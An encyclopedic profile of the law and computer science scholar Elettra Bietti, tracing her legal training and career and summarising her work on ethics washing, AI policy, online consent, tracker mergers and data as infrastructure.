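# Elettra Bietti: legal career and scholarship on technology, data and platform power

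## Education, legal practice and academic career

Elettra Bietti is a legal scholar who studies digital platforms, data and antitrust. She is an associate professor of law and computer science at Northeastern University in Boston, jointly appointed in the School of Law and the Khoury College of Computer Sciences. *Elettra Bietti*, her Northeastern Law faculty profile, describes her approach to law as "sensitive to infrastructural and collective concerns in the digital economy". Roughly, this means she focuses less on individual users or sales than on the shared systems everybody online depends on, and on who controls them.

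A digital platform is a company or service, such as Google Search or Apple's App Store, that connects groups of users and sets the terms on which they deal with one another. Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, prohibits monopolization, harmful mergers and anticompetitive agreements. Data protection law governs the collection and use of personal data, and its main example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Lawyers have mostly treated the two fields as separate specialties. Bietti practiced antitrust law for four years before she took up data protection, and much of her research concerns where the two overlap.

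### Legal training and practice

In 2006–07 Bietti took a humanities class at the Lycée Louis-le-Grand in Paris that prepares students for the entrance examinations to the *grandes écoles*. She then studied law at University College London (UCL) and graduated in 2011 with an undergraduate law degree (LL.B.) and first-class honors.

Bietti was already engaged with legal philosophy in London. According to her February 2025 CV (Bietti, 2025), she edited two UCL journals, one on jurisprudence and one on human rights, and worked in 2010–11 as research assistant to the legal philosopher Stephen Guest. Guest was preparing the third edition of a book on Ronald Dworkin, who argued that judges cannot work out what the law is without some moral reasoning. Her first listed publication, from 2010, is about how copyright law should define art. She had also done an antitrust internship in 2008 at the Rome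 office of the law firm Clifford Chance.

Bietti first went to Harvard Law School in 2011 for the LL.M., a one-year master's degree in law. She finished it in 2012 and joined the New York bar in 2013.

From 2012 to 2016, Bietti was an associate in the Brussels and London offices of Allen & Overy, a large international law firm with roots in London. She worked on competition law and intellectual property litigation. Northeastern Law describes her work as cross-border corporate transactions and intellectual property disputes. For a competition lawyer, a cross-border deal usually involves merger control, which means notifying the authorities of a planned merger and arguing that it will not harm competition. In *Elettra Bietti*, Khoury College of Computer Sciences traces her interest in technology to this job, in which she represented technology and pharmaceutical companies. She would later want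 the law to regulate the technology industry more closely.

During her last year at the firm, she took a part-time postgraduate diploma in intellectual property law and practice at Oxford. She qualified in England and Wales in 2016.

Bietti's February 2025 CV lists a 2017 post as vice president for business affairs at Montecristo International Entertainment, a film company in California, where she handled intellectual property agreements. She dropped the entry from the August 2025 version. Both versions include a spring 2017 teaching assistantship for a European copyright course at Trinity College Dublin.

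Bietti's CV lists her as a legal advisor to Privacy International, a London charity that campaigns against surveillance by governments and companies, from 2017 to 2021. It is unclear how much work this involved. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium wrote in a biography from her doctoral years that she "regularly volunteers" for the charity, while the Berkman Klein Center mentions only that she sometimes advises and collaborates with groups of this kind. Since nearly all of the period falls within her doctorate, the role was probably a side commitment and at least partly unpaid.

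In 2017 Bietti and Frederike Kaltheuner published an article on profiling and automated decision-making under the GDPR, a year before companies had to comply with it. In 2020 Bietti, a former competition lawyer, wrote an explainer for the charity Privacy International on competition, data and interoperability, which is the ability of products from different companies to work together and exchange data.

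### The Harvard doctorate

Bietti returned to Harvard Law School in 2017 for an S.J.D. (Doctor of Juridical Science) and completed it in 2022. The S.J.D. is a research doctorate in law, comparable to a Ph.D., that Harvard and some other American law schools offer. It differs from the J.D., the three-year professional degree that most American lawyers hold. S.J.D. candidates already have law degrees, normally including an LL.M., and many want to become law professors. At Harvard they study a set of fields under faculty supervisors, take an oral examination, and write and defend a dissertation.

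Bietti's dissertation was "Law, Freedom and Power in the Digital Platform Economy". Harvard Law School lists the fields she prepared for it and the professor responsible for each.

Yochai Benkler was Bietti's principal supervisor and covered internet regulation, law and policy. He is best known for *The Wealth of Networks*, a 2006 book on how people produce information together online without a firm or price system to organize them. Urs Gasser supervised a comparison of European and American approaches to internet law and privacy, a subject that suited Bietti because she had qualified as a lawyer on both sides of the Atlantic.

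The other two fields were largely philosophical. Bietti studied constitutional theory, political philosophy and "nonconsequentialist" ethics with Richard Fallon, a constitutional scholar. Nonconsequentialists hold that whether an action is right depends not only on its results but also on things such as rights, duties and the way people treat one another. Lucas Stanczyk, of Harvard's philosophy department, supervised a further field in political philosophy and was the only committee member from outside the law school.

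The dissertation draws heavily on philosophy, which changes the questions one can ask about technology companies. A nonconsequentialist can object that a platform decides what its users see and whom they can reach without giving them a say, even if the service is excellent and free. Someone who judges the platform only by its results may have little to complain about if those results are good. The words "freedom" and "power" in the dissertation's title suggest the nonconsequentialist objection. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI that published an essay by Bietti in 2021, likewise introduced her as working on platform power through moral and political philosophy.

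Her longest affiliation from these years is with the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a Harvard research center that began at the law school in the 1990s. Lawyers, computer scientists, social scientists and people from outside the university work there on how the internet affects law and public life. Two of her four supervisors helped run it, Benkler as a faculty co-director and Gasser as executive director for much of her doctorate. Bietti coordinated a reading group at the center from 2017 to 2021, spoke at its public events, and wrote for its online publication about disputes of the time, including Twitter's treatment of Donald Trump.

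Sources differ on her title at the Berkman Klein Center. Harvard Law School and the Ada Lovelace Institute list her as an "affiliate" from 2017. In her CV, she uses "faculty associate" for the whole period since 2017, and the center uses that title now. Most likely, the title changed after she took a faculty post, and she applied the current one to the whole period in her CV.

Several other institutions housed or paid for parts of the doctorate. The amounts below come from Bietti, in the August 2025 CV.

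| Academic year | Institution | Role | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Berkman Klein Center, Harvard | Affiliate | $30,000 |
| 2018–19 | Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics, Harvard | Eugene P. Beard Graduate Fellow | $35,000 |
| 2019–20 | Trinity Hall, University of Cambridge | Visiting scholar | $28,000 |
| 2021–22 | Weatherhead Center for International Affairs, Harvard | Graduate fellow | $15,000 |
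| 2021–22 | Information Society Project, Yale Law School | Fellow | $6,000 |

In May 2019 the blog of the Safra Center, Harvard's university-wide center for ethics, carried a short version of Bietti's working paper on how platforms lock users into producing data. In January 2020 she presented a paper on tech ethics at a computer science conference in Barcelona. She was also a Kennedy-Sinclair Scholar at Cambridge. Among her contacts there, the one most evident in her publications is Jennifer Cobbe, who taught technology law. Bietti and Cobbe wrote two essays in 2020 about platforms and the welfare state during the Covid-19 pandemic.

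Bietti has been a fellow at the Information Society Project, a Yale Law School center on law and information technology, since 2020. She edited its white papers on the "digital public sphere" from 2020 to 2022 and organized its annual conference for scholars of free expression in 2022.

Bietti taught most in 2020–21, a year for which her CV lists no award. In the fall she was a teaching fellow in Cass Sunstein and Samantha Power's Harvard course on bringing about change. In the spring she taught in Gasser's course on comparative digital privacy and led a reading group at Yale on the theory and regulation of digital platforms. Earlier, she had been a teaching fellow for Lawrence Lessig's spring 2018 course on governing virtual worlds and had advised LL.M. students on their papers.

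### The New York fellowship

After Harvard, Bietti held a joint postdoctoral fellowship at two New York research centers, one in a law school and the other on a technology campus.

The law school half was at New York University's Information Law Institute. The institute's *Research* lists its current areas of work. The first is privacy and data protection, often comparing American and European law. The second, "law and complexity", uses methods such as network science and computer simulation to help design policy. The third is accountability for AI and automated decisions, where the institute asks which institutions are needed in addition to good engineering.

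The other half was at the Digital Life Initiative at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in the city. Taft's *Call for Applications*, a notice for the initiative's 2023 fellowships, describes its field as ethics, politics and quality of life in digital societies. Taft's call for the previous year, *2022 Fellowships at the Digital Life Initiative, Cornell Tech*, is closer to Bietti's own interests. It invited proposals on platform governance, content moderation, surveillance and "digital political economy", among other subjects.

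Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher by training, connects the two places. Her book *Privacy in Context* argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting it came from. For example, it may be fine for a patient to disclose something to a doctor but not for the same disclosure to go to an employer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Helen Nissenbaum* identifies her as the founding director of the Digital Life Initiative. The 2022 call went out on her behalf. According to the Information Law Institute's *People*, she had also directed the NYU institute and founded its Privacy Research Group. Katherine Strandburg, a privacy and innovation scholar who was a physicist before going into law, is the institute's faculty director as of 2026–27.

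UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *NYU Information Law Institute Research Fellowships Available for 2018-19* (2018) gives the general terms of a fellowship on the NYU side. The institute asked fellows to divide their time between their own research, joint projects under faculty supervision and planning events, and to attend the Privacy Research Group every week. Teaching was optional. The notice predates Bietti's term by four years and does not concern the joint post, but what she did in New York matches it fairly well. She presented her work in the seminar series of both centers in 2022, and in May 2023 she organized a roundtable conference at NYU on antimonopoly policy and regional regulation of digital markets. Privacy Research Group's *PRG News Roundup, March 8, 2023* (2023) also lists her as the contact for a conference on law and political economy at Harvard that spring.

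In this period, the Economic Security Project, an American advocacy organization, supported her research with a $30,000 grant for antimonopoly work, and the FACE Foundation, which funds French-American exchange, supported it with a $20,000 grant. She was a fellow of the University of Milan's Information Society Law Center in the same year.

The sources disagree about how long the fellowship lasted. Bietti dates it 2022–2023. Khoury College of Computer Sciences puts it at a year and a half, which would mean a start around January 2022 if she stayed until Northeastern took over in July 2023. But the Digital Life Initiative only began considering applications for its 2022 class on January 15 of that year. Unless she came in by some other route, the college's figure looks like a generous rounding. (The name of the post varies as well. Most biographies have "postdoctoral fellow", while Bietti's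 CV has "postgraduate academic fellow". They all mean the same job.)

### Northeastern

Northeastern hired Bietti while she was still in New York. Northeastern Law announced the appointment on January 17, 2023, in *Elettra Bietti Joins Northeastern as Assistant Professor of Law and Computer Science*, with a starting date of July 15. In the announcement, Dean James Hackney pointed to her use of moral and political philosophy, history and computer science, and described her research as a case for "a recalibration of the relation between individual and collective interests".

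Under her joint appointment, Bietti teaches for both Khoury College and the law school. Her first course, The Regulation of Technology in the Digital Platform Economy, began at Khoury in fall 2023. At the law school, she has taught Contracts to first-year students since spring 2024 and Antitrust since fall 2024. Contracts is relevant to her research because a platform's terms of service are a contract that users accept without any chance to bargain. Khoury also lists privacy among the subjects she teaches.

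Her research has also moved somewhat toward computer science. Khoury lists her research areas as human–computer interaction, security and privacy, technology policy, and algorithms and theory. Her recent publications include a paper for a 2026 IEEE symposium on computer security about the argument that interoperability and security conflict. Most of her major articles, however, have appeared in law reviews.

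Bietti's August 2025 CV lists her as an assistant professor. Both Northeastern schools now list her as an associate professor, but neither gives the date of the promotion or mentions tenure. The new title doesn't show whether she has tenure, because some American law schools promote people to associate professor before deciding on it.

Bietti and Filippo Lancieri chair the US East Coast chapter of the Academic Society for Competition Law, an international association of antitrust scholars. In April 2025 she organized a workshop at Northeastern on competition for people's attention. She has been on the panel of experts of the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports court cases over digital rights in Europe, since 2019.

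More recently, she spoke at the Massachusetts State House in support of two bills, H1564 and S1016, according to *Bietti Testifies on Rental Pricing Software Bills* in Northeastern Law Magazine (summer 2026). The bills concern landlords who use commercial software such as RealPage to coordinate rents. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but landlords who all follow the same program's recommendations may never have communicated with each other, which makes an agreement difficult to prove. The bills would lighten the burden on people who sue these landlords. Bietti told legislators that this mattered because existing law makes collusion through algorithms so hard to establish.

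## Ethics washing, ethics bashing and AI policy

In the late 2010s, Google, Microsoft and IBM published principles for AI, several technology companies set up ethics boards, and a few hired philosophers. Critics said most of this was public relations. Bietti agreed, but she thought some critics had also dismissed ethics itself.

Bietti (2020) made this argument in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, which she presented in Barcelona at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing (FAT*). The *Journal of Social Computing* published a revised version in *Technology Ethics in Action*, a special issue by Green, McNealy and colleagues (2021). Every contributor had belonged to a working group on ethical technology that met weekly at the Berkman Klein Center from 2017 to 2020, so those who disagreed in the issue knew each other's views well.

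### The two terms

Ethics washing is a company's use of ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible and avoid regulation. Bietti takes the term from Ben Wagner, who wrote about it in 2018. Her examples include in-house philosophers with little say over company policy, and apps that nudge people to spend less time on them but leave the product's risks unchanged.

Bietti argues that even well-intentioned work can be ethics washing if the people doing it are limited in what they may question. For example, a company's ethicist might find that a facial recognition system identifies white faces more accurately than black ones. Fixing the error is fine, but the ethicist also needs to be free to ask whether the police should have the system at all.

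"Ethics bashing" is Bietti's own term for an error made by critics. In 2020 she defined it as trivializing ethics and moral philosophy by treating them as ready-made tools or structures, such as ethics boards. In 2021 she added the habit of reducing ethics to a simplistic alternative to law or justice. Companies engage in ethics washing, usually to their own advantage, while people who engage in ethics bashing often have nothing to gain from it. They wrongly infer from companies' abuse of the word "ethics" that ethics is worthless.

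Bietti thinks ethics-washing companies and ethics-bashing critics both treat moral inquiry only as a means to an end. In her view, it can have intrinsic value, which lies in doing it honestly for its own sake, as well as instrumental value, which lies in its results. She argues that the more outside goals such as profit or reputation drive the inquiry, the less it is worth to society.

### Three misunderstandings

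In the 2020 abstract Bietti attributes three misunderstandings to ethics bashing.

One mistake Bietti attributes to critics is treating ethics as a cover-up. They see a company hide behind ethical language and conclude that this is the purpose of ethics. Bietti replies that corporate "ethics" may have nothing ethical in it, in which case the fault lies with the company. In a February 2021 talk on the paper at the University of Toronto, she described the mistake differently, as seeing philosophy as a formal method so open to abuse that it is inherently flawed. The new wording seems fairer to the critics, since a person can complain about a façade without holding any view of philosophy.

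Bietti says she will use "ethics" for the moral rhetoric of technology circles and "moral philosophy" for the discipline, but later in the same article she insists that "ethics" must cover more than what companies make of it. A critic who attacks "ethics" in the corporate sense is therefore using the word as she first defined it, so it's not obvious that this critic is engaged in ethics bashing.

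Another misunderstanding is that philosophy competes with political representation and social organizing. In 2021 Bietti added that philosophy is also wrongly seen as competing with law. Her main example is Paul Nemitz, who asked which AI problems society can safely leave to ethics and which need enforceable rules made by a democratic process. Following Dworkin, Bietti objects that this treats law and morality as separate.

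This is a respectable position in legal philosophy, but Nemitz doesn't need to deny it. He is asking who can force a company to comply, and that question remains whatever one thinks about the nature of law. Bietti reaches a similar conclusion because she holds that morality itself requires effective laws and outside checks on machine learning systems.

The last misunderstanding is that moral philosophy is too remote for practical problems. Bietti concedes that philosophy is slow and abstract, and that it rarely suits an op-ed or a quick policy fix. She also accepts that some attempts to apply it have gone badly, such as the Moral Machine experiment. Researchers at MIT turned the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save when someone must die, into an online game and used the answers to suggest rules for self-driving cars. Critics objected that this stripped the reasoning of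 its context. Bietti responds by calling for more philosophy that pays attention to context, and cites Nissenbaum's work on privacy as a model. She also considers slowness an advantage in an industry that prides itself on moving fast.

### What moral philosophy is for

Bietti argues that moral philosophy is a way of judging between policies. It does not itself prescribe a policy, and in particular it does not recommend that companies regulate themselves.

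She illustrates this with surveillance. One objection is that people who know they are watched censor themselves and develop less freely. Someone who holds this view might accept some uses of personal data, such as personalized job opportunities, if they are empowering and equally available. Another is that surveillance causes harms such as discrimination, which suggests rules to reduce them. Someone who thinks covert surveillance fails to respect people as equals may want to ban nearly all of it. So someone who only finds surveillance "creepy" does not yet know which law to support. Bietti wants people to test such intuitions against principles and revise both, a method she takes from John Rawls.

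She then applies moral reasoning to corporate ethics. She argues that self-regulation can be acceptable where a public agency would be ineffective and the company's own rules would improve matters. But she finds most corporate ethics work inadequate. It does little for society because the company controls it, and it loses much of its intrinsic value when employees are not free to follow an argument to its conclusion. It can also mislead the public into thinking that somebody has dealt with the problem.

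One of Bietti's main examples is Facebook's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review decisions about what users may post. She grants that the board may make those decisions more transparent, but she thinks it draws attention away from the algorithms that choose what people see, which Facebook can still design as it likes.

Bietti uses a few well-known episodes to support her claim that companies control ethics work. In December 2020 Google fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, which Bietti credits to the political pressure after George Floyd's death rather than to IBM's ethics process. Axon, which sells equipment to police forces, fits her argument less well, because its own ethics board recognized that facial recognition needed public oversight.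 Bietti mentions this but says that company boards can hardly initiate strong restrictions.

### Google's advisory council

Bietti opens the 2021 article with Google's external council on AI. Walker (2019) announced the council for Google on March 26, 2019, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. (Bietti's article misdates the announcement to May.) The council was to complement Google's internal process for applying its AI Principles, published in June 2018.

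One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. MIT Technology Review reported that nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition for her removal over her views on LGBT people, immigrants and the environment. On April 4, Google ended the whole council.

Bietti considers Google's advisory council an example of ethics washing. She judges such a board by whether its decisions can constrain what Google does for profit, and a diverse membership does not make up for lacking that power. The council could only advise, and Google closed it after nine days. That was too short a time to show what the members would have done, so the case for calling it ethics washing depends on how Google designed it.

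At least one member of Google's council, the AI researcher Bryson, took it seriously. Bryson (2019) wrote that it is valuable to have people who criticize forcefully, whatever the consequences, but still listen and change their minds. According to the Press Herald, Bryson hoped that Google really wanted help with hard problems and would find another way to get it. The same report included a call for principles with binding commitments and external oversight, which is closer to what Bietti wants.

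Bietti doesn't say who, if anyone, bashed ethics in this affair, so we have to apply her definition. The employees who signed the petition did not bash ethics, because they made a moral objection to a particular appointment. Someone who took the council's collapse as proof that AI ethics is a sham would fit the definition much better.

Philosophical inquiry would also have widened the argument to include the council's lack of power, since removing James would have met the petitioners' demand without making the council any more powerful. Bietti's method clarifies, but doesn't resolve, a conflict between her own principles over who belongs on such a body. She praises philosophy for helping people with opposed views find common ground, which favors a broad membership. But she also says that anyone who builds a space for ethical debate must first deal with unequal power within it, which counts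 against including James.

Google has also since changed the principles the council was meant to support. All Tech Is Human's *A Vanishing Act* criticizes the company for removing its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. The removal supports Bietti's point about who makes the final decision, because a company that writes its own limits can delete them.

### Politics, law and later replies

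Ben Green, who edited the special issue, would rather have data scientists think about politics than ethics. He uses "politics" broadly to mean negotiating between competing perspectives, values and goals. In one of his examples, American cities in the 1920s called in traffic engineers as neutral experts. The engineers retimed the signals to let cars flow freely, which helped turn streets into places where pedestrians did not belong. Green thinks tech ethics tends to miss choices like this because it focuses on the conduct of individual engineers.

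Bietti cites Green's article when she criticizes artificial divisions between ethics, justice and political action. But Green also writes that ethics gives data scientists useful frameworks, and his introduction to the issue calls moral philosophy essential to studying technology, so it would be unfair to call him an ethics basher.

The remaining disagreement between Green and Bietti is mostly about strategy. Green believes technology companies have enough influence to make their narrow version of ethics the dominant one, so philosophers who defend "ethics" may unintentionally lend those companies credibility. Bietti would rather contest the word's meaning, and wants ethics work to move outside companies and stop depending mainly on their money. Her conceptual point seems right, but it doesn't show that her strategy would work.

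Lily Hu, another contributor, gives a reason to doubt it, arguing that even independent ethics groups depend on the industry for more than funding. Many try to bring about change by persuading companies to adopt their proposals, so they matter only as long as companies listen. Moving the work to a university or a charity would not remove this dependence.

Salomé Viljoen examines the critics who want law instead of ethics and argues that companies can use law for cover much as they use ethics. In 2017, when Uber faced several scandals, its board hired the former US attorney general Eric Holder to investigate the workplace culture. The chief executive lost his job and the company promised to obey the law, but it kept the business model that squeezed its drivers. Microsoft similarly backed regulation of facial recognition while resisting a ban.

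Viljoen argues that law helped build the technology industry, through contract, property and employment rules, and that companies lobby over new laws. Amazon, for example, drafted a privacy bill that Virginia later passed. This supports Bietti against people who treat law as an alternative to ethics that is free of corporate influence. But it also means that Bietti, who calls for "effective laws", would need to say what those laws should achieve and for whom.

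Berjon, a technologist, later added "ethicswishing" to the distinction, meaning the belief that good intentions and technical knowledge are enough to build technology for social good. He treats washing as intentionally malicious, whereas Bietti's account does not depend on intent. Berjon would say that a well-meaning engineer whose ethics project changes nothing is ethicswishing, while Bietti could still see the engineer as part of ethics washing.

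The older suspicion also persists in Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), which presents AI ethics as a favorite philosophy of billionaires and claims that companies building large language models typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their projects. The complaint about hiring is a standard charge of ethics washing. The remark about AI ethics as a whole is closer to what Bietti calls bashing, but it is also a moral criticism, which lends some support to her view that critics of ethics are doing ethics too.

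### Comments on AI policy

In 2020 Bietti also joined in a response to the European Commission's White Paper on AI. The paper, published that February, proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI and was an early step toward the EU's AI Act. Her CV lists the response among her online essays.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. That December, Bietti, Newman, Dubal and others assessed it in *Seven Reactions to Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the LPE Project, a network of scholars who study law and political economy.

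She wrote that the order lacked a coherent vision of competition and innovation. Part of it relied on self-regulation and technical tools, including privacy-enhancing technologies, in a country without a general privacy law. She linked this to the industry's long-standing argument that it should govern itself and, as in her earlier work, gave in-house ethicists as an example. Other parts gave the government a much larger role. The order encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to use its rulemaking power to promote competition, and it raised concerns about dominant firms' control of chips, data and cloud services.

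Bietti called the incoherence "both a blessing and a curse" because it left regulators with problems of interpretation but also let them try several approaches while the technology was changing. She saw the order as a pragmatic attempt, made in the hope that some of its proposals might avert a large-scale catastrophe and that some coherence would emerge over time. She did not specify what kind of catastrophe. She herself hoped that the industry's case for deregulation would start to give way to a stronger role for government in keeping the information economy just and plural.

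Others in the group were more critical of the order. Veena Dubal, a labor law scholar, argued that it did little more about workplace surveillance than ask agencies for guidelines, and that some practices should be banned outright. Viljoen welcomed the plan for a public AI research resource but warned that it would probably have to rent computing power from Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. Bietti's charitable reading depended on the experiments having time to produce something coherent, which an executive order could not guarantee because the next president, acting alone, could revoke it.

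Her later comments on AI focus more on markets. In July 2025 the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quoted her view that AI's need for data and computing power makes market concentration almost certain.

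## Data, consent and attention

Bietti's expectation that AI markets will concentrate depends on her view of data, which she developed in stages. In 2020 she was writing about the box people tick to accept a privacy policy. By 2025 she was writing about the whole system of datasets, software and chips behind it, and said little about the individual user.

### Consent as a free pass

Under "notice and consent", a company publishes its terms, the user clicks to agree, and the company may then collect and use the data it described. Bietti (2020), in *Consent as a Free Pass*, grants that consent usually has moral force. A homeowner's invitation, for example, turns what would be trespassing into a visit. But it also removes the homeowner's grounds for complaint, and Bietti argues that consent online mostly has this second effect. A company can answer objections to its profiling by pointing to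 the click, although the user had no say in the terms and could hardly have foreseen their consequences.

Bietti thinks consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable only if people are able to give up the right in question, their consent does not significantly harm anyone else, and it does not result from an objectionable imbalance of power. She argues that consent to platforms' practices meets none of these conditions.

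People cannot give up some rights even if they want to. Bietti cites a French case in which people with dwarfism could not validly agree to let nightclub customers throw them for money, because the practice violated their dignity. She would also not let people waive protection from covert manipulation, such as political messages targeted using their behavioral profiles. People can still give up some privacy. A patient can tell a doctor about a disease, and someone who posts a video on YouTube can't complain that people watch it. But that person can complain if YouTube uses the video to decide which ads to show them, because they chose to share the video and did not choose to be profiled.

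Bietti points out that sharing data can harm others, because one person's data helps algorithms make predictions about similar people who agreed to nothing. She also cites an experiment by Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker to show that people choose inconsistently. In it, people who said they cared about privacy readily gave away their friends' email addresses for pizza. The experiment may be an even better example of harm to others, since the friends had no say.

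To illustrate the condition about power, she imagines a schoolboy, Bill, whom John has bullied for a long time. One day Bill hands John his snack without being threatened. He has consented, but that hardly justifies John in taking it. Bietti thinks ticking a consent box is closer to this than to two friends sharing food. The analogy is a bit strained, because a platform's users don't normally click out of fear. Her other argument is more convincing. Following the political theorist Steven Lukes, she says power can also work by shaping what people want and which alternatives they can imagine. Companies have promoted consent as empowerment, and regulators have responded by trying to improve disclosures instead of limiting what companies do with data.

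Bietti considers several defenses of consent. One is that it lets companies innovate without waiting for a regulator's permission. She replies that light regulation tends to favor established companies. Another is that private companies compete to keep data secure and keep the government out of users' lives, but she argues that consent encourages companies to store more data, which makes leaks more dangerous, and that governments can still demand it. The last is that users get services for free. Bietti answers that in exchange they expose themselves to covert and sometimes discriminatory treatment. This seems her weakest reply, since a user could understand the exchange and still want it.

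She also rejects the charge of paternalism, using a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Restricting a choice for people's own good can be justified if the wrong choice is very harmful, having the choice does little to protect them, they lose little of the symbolic value of deciding for themselves, and the mistake is so common that the restriction doesn't mark anyone as inferior. Bietti thinks privacy terms roughly meet these conditions.

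A defender could still object that the condition about power would invalidate too many agreements. Employees and tenants also sign standard terms written by a stronger party, and few people conclude that their agreement has no force. Bietti can reply that employment and housing law already set terms that nobody can sign away. She wants roughly the same for data, with democratically chosen limits on what companies may collect and do. She praises the parts of the GDPR that don't rely on users, such as the duty to collect no more data than necessary. She also sees promise in cooperatives that would bargain with platforms for their members, although members would presumably have to consent to joining.

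Corren, in *Consent Burden*, likewise argues that consent often hands unchecked regulatory power to companies, and proposes using the burden it places on people to tell when this has happened. That burden includes the information they must absorb, the decisions they must make and the difficulty of asserting their rights in court. If it is high, companies are probably too powerful and the regulator has probably done too little. Corren therefore treats the problem as a matter of degree, whereas Bietti thinks consent on platforms can't empower people, however well a company designs the form.

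### When trackers merge

Someone who clicks "I agree" at least knows which company is asking, but people tracked by a third party often don't know who is collecting their data. A news site or a game includes another company's code, perhaps to count visitors or show ads, and the code sends that company a record of what each visitor does. Since the same code may run on thousands of sites, the company can profile people who have never heard of it.

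In *Dissolving Privacy, One Merger at a Time* (Binns and Bietti, 2020), Bietti and the computer scientist Reuben Binns, then at Oxford, examined what happens when tracking companies buy each other. They used measurements from *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (Binns, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), which looked for trackers on 5,000 of the most visited websites and in 5,000 popular Android apps between November 2016 and January 2017. They then identified who owned each tracker and which owners had merged, and counted the sites and apps whose data each deal made it possible to combine.

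Suppose one company tracks people on sites 1, 2 and 3, and another tracks them on sites 3 and 4. If the two merge, the combined company tracks people on all four sites. It could then connect what a person did on sites 1 and 2 with what they did on site 4, which neither company could do before.

They found 42 significant deals. By their count, at least one of five competition authorities (American, EU, British, French or Italian) had looked at 21 of them, mostly briefly. Only five deals received an in-depth review, and those reviews produced seven decisions. Four of the decisions discussed how combining data related to privacy, and all four dismissed the concern.

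Google's purchase of DoubleClick is the best example. DoubleClick placed ads on other companies' websites and recorded who saw them, while Google knew what people searched for. The European Commission, which cleared the deal in March 2008, explained that the merged company could use IP addresses, cookies and connection times to match the two databases and link someone's searches to the pages they had visited.

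The European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) nevertheless concluded that the merger would not increase Google's market power, mainly because DoubleClick's contracts with advertisers stopped it from using one advertiser's browsing data to target ads for others. The European Commission noted, though, that the parties could waive or renegotiate these contracts. Both authorities also left privacy to other laws.

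FTC commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour dissented. She pointed out that antitrust analysis covered the interests of Google's and DoubleClick's customers, the publishers and advertisers who would benefit from more data. It left out the interests of the people whose data it was, because they had no business relationship with either company. Harbour wanted the FTC to impose safeguards and was uncomfortable relying on nonbinding promises from executives.

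She was right to be. In 2016 Google changed its privacy policy so that it could connect DoubleClick's browsing records with people's Google accounts. It asked existing account holders to agree and turned the setting on by default for new ones.

Binns and Bietti estimate that Google's merger with DoubleClick could newly combine data from 4,872 sites and apps. But they used measurements from about nine years after the merger. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far DoubleClick would have spread without Google, so the figure partly reflects the merger's own effects. They also assume that merged companies combine their data.

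A count of sites is also a poor measure of how sensitive the data is. Binns and Bietti use Adobe's purchase of the ad network TubeMogul to show how a merger might link someone's visits to a health site with the political news they read. Yet their table lists zero new combinations for this deal, perhaps because Adobe was already tracking the same sites in the sample. A regulator who screened mergers by this number alone would not have flagged the deal.

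There is stronger evidence about what the authorities failed to ask. When the European Commission reviewed Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn in 2016, it defined LinkedIn's data as information about LinkedIn's "users", without making clear whether that included people whom LinkedIn's ad network tracked elsewhere. Many other deals were never reviewed, because merger notification rules usually depend on revenue and a company can hold a lot of data while earning little. Germany and Austria have added thresholds based on the price of the deal, which catch some of these cases.

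Blocking more mergers would not always help privacy. It can prevent a few large trackers from building very detailed profiles, but it can also leave people exposed to many smaller companies that each have less data about them. Binns and Bietti recognize this trade-off and want competition and data protection authorities to address it together.

In 2020, Bietti and the international law scholar Roxana Vatanparast wrote "Data Waste", a short essay for the *Harvard International Law Journal*'s website about the environmental costs of data-driven systems. In her later work on infrastructure, Bietti returns to their point that data needs machines, energy and materials.

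### Data as infrastructure

In an essay for ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, Bietti objects to the common comparison of data to oil, which suggests a substance that companies dig up and sell. She argues that data gets its form and value from the people who collect and use it, and that it is usually the by-product of a process somebody designed for a purpose.

Bietti (2024) develops this in *Data is Infrastructure*, published the following July in an issue of *Theoretical Inquiries in Law* on AI and competition. She argues that companies rarely trade data. Mostly they use it internally to profile users, train models, make predictions and extend their products, and then sell the results. An advertiser on Facebook, for example, pays to reach a certain kind of person but never receives the data Facebook used to find them.

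Bietti sees infrastructure as a shared resource, such as a road, that many activities depend on and that should therefore be regulated in the public interest. She calls data "infrastructure" to mean that it is a critical input, that it serves collective functions, and that it cannot sensibly be separated from the other digital resources around it, including protocols, algorithms, semiconductors and platform interfaces.

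A search engine shows why the separation is difficult. Its interface determines what people can click on and so what the company can record. Algorithms use those clicks and a lot of computing power to improve the rankings, and better rankings attract more users, who produce more clicks. If a court ordered the company to give a competitor last year's clicks, the data would be useful, but the competitor would still lack the users who produce new clicks every day and perhaps the chips to learn from them.

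This is why Bietti finds the usual legal remedies too narrow. Data sharing hands over only one part of the system. Individual controls, including consent and ownership rights, let people decide about their own records, but a model trained on data from millions of people barely changes when one of them opts out. Data separation, which forbids a company to combine certain datasets, still lets the company decide what to collect and what to build. Her view of separation seems to have changed. In 2020 she welcomed a German decision that barred Facebook from combining data from different sources without users' consent, although she disliked its reliance on consent. She now lists separation among the limited solutions.

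Instead of these remedies, she wants regulation to direct how companies produce, store and manage data toward public uses. One existing model is public utility regulation, which places continuing duties such as open access or fair terms on essential suppliers. It fits electricity better than data in one respect, because most people agree on what electricity is for, whereas hospitals, advertisers and police forces could all claim that their use of a dataset serves the public. Open access alone could make surveillance easier, and a regulator would have to make a political choice about which uses count as public.

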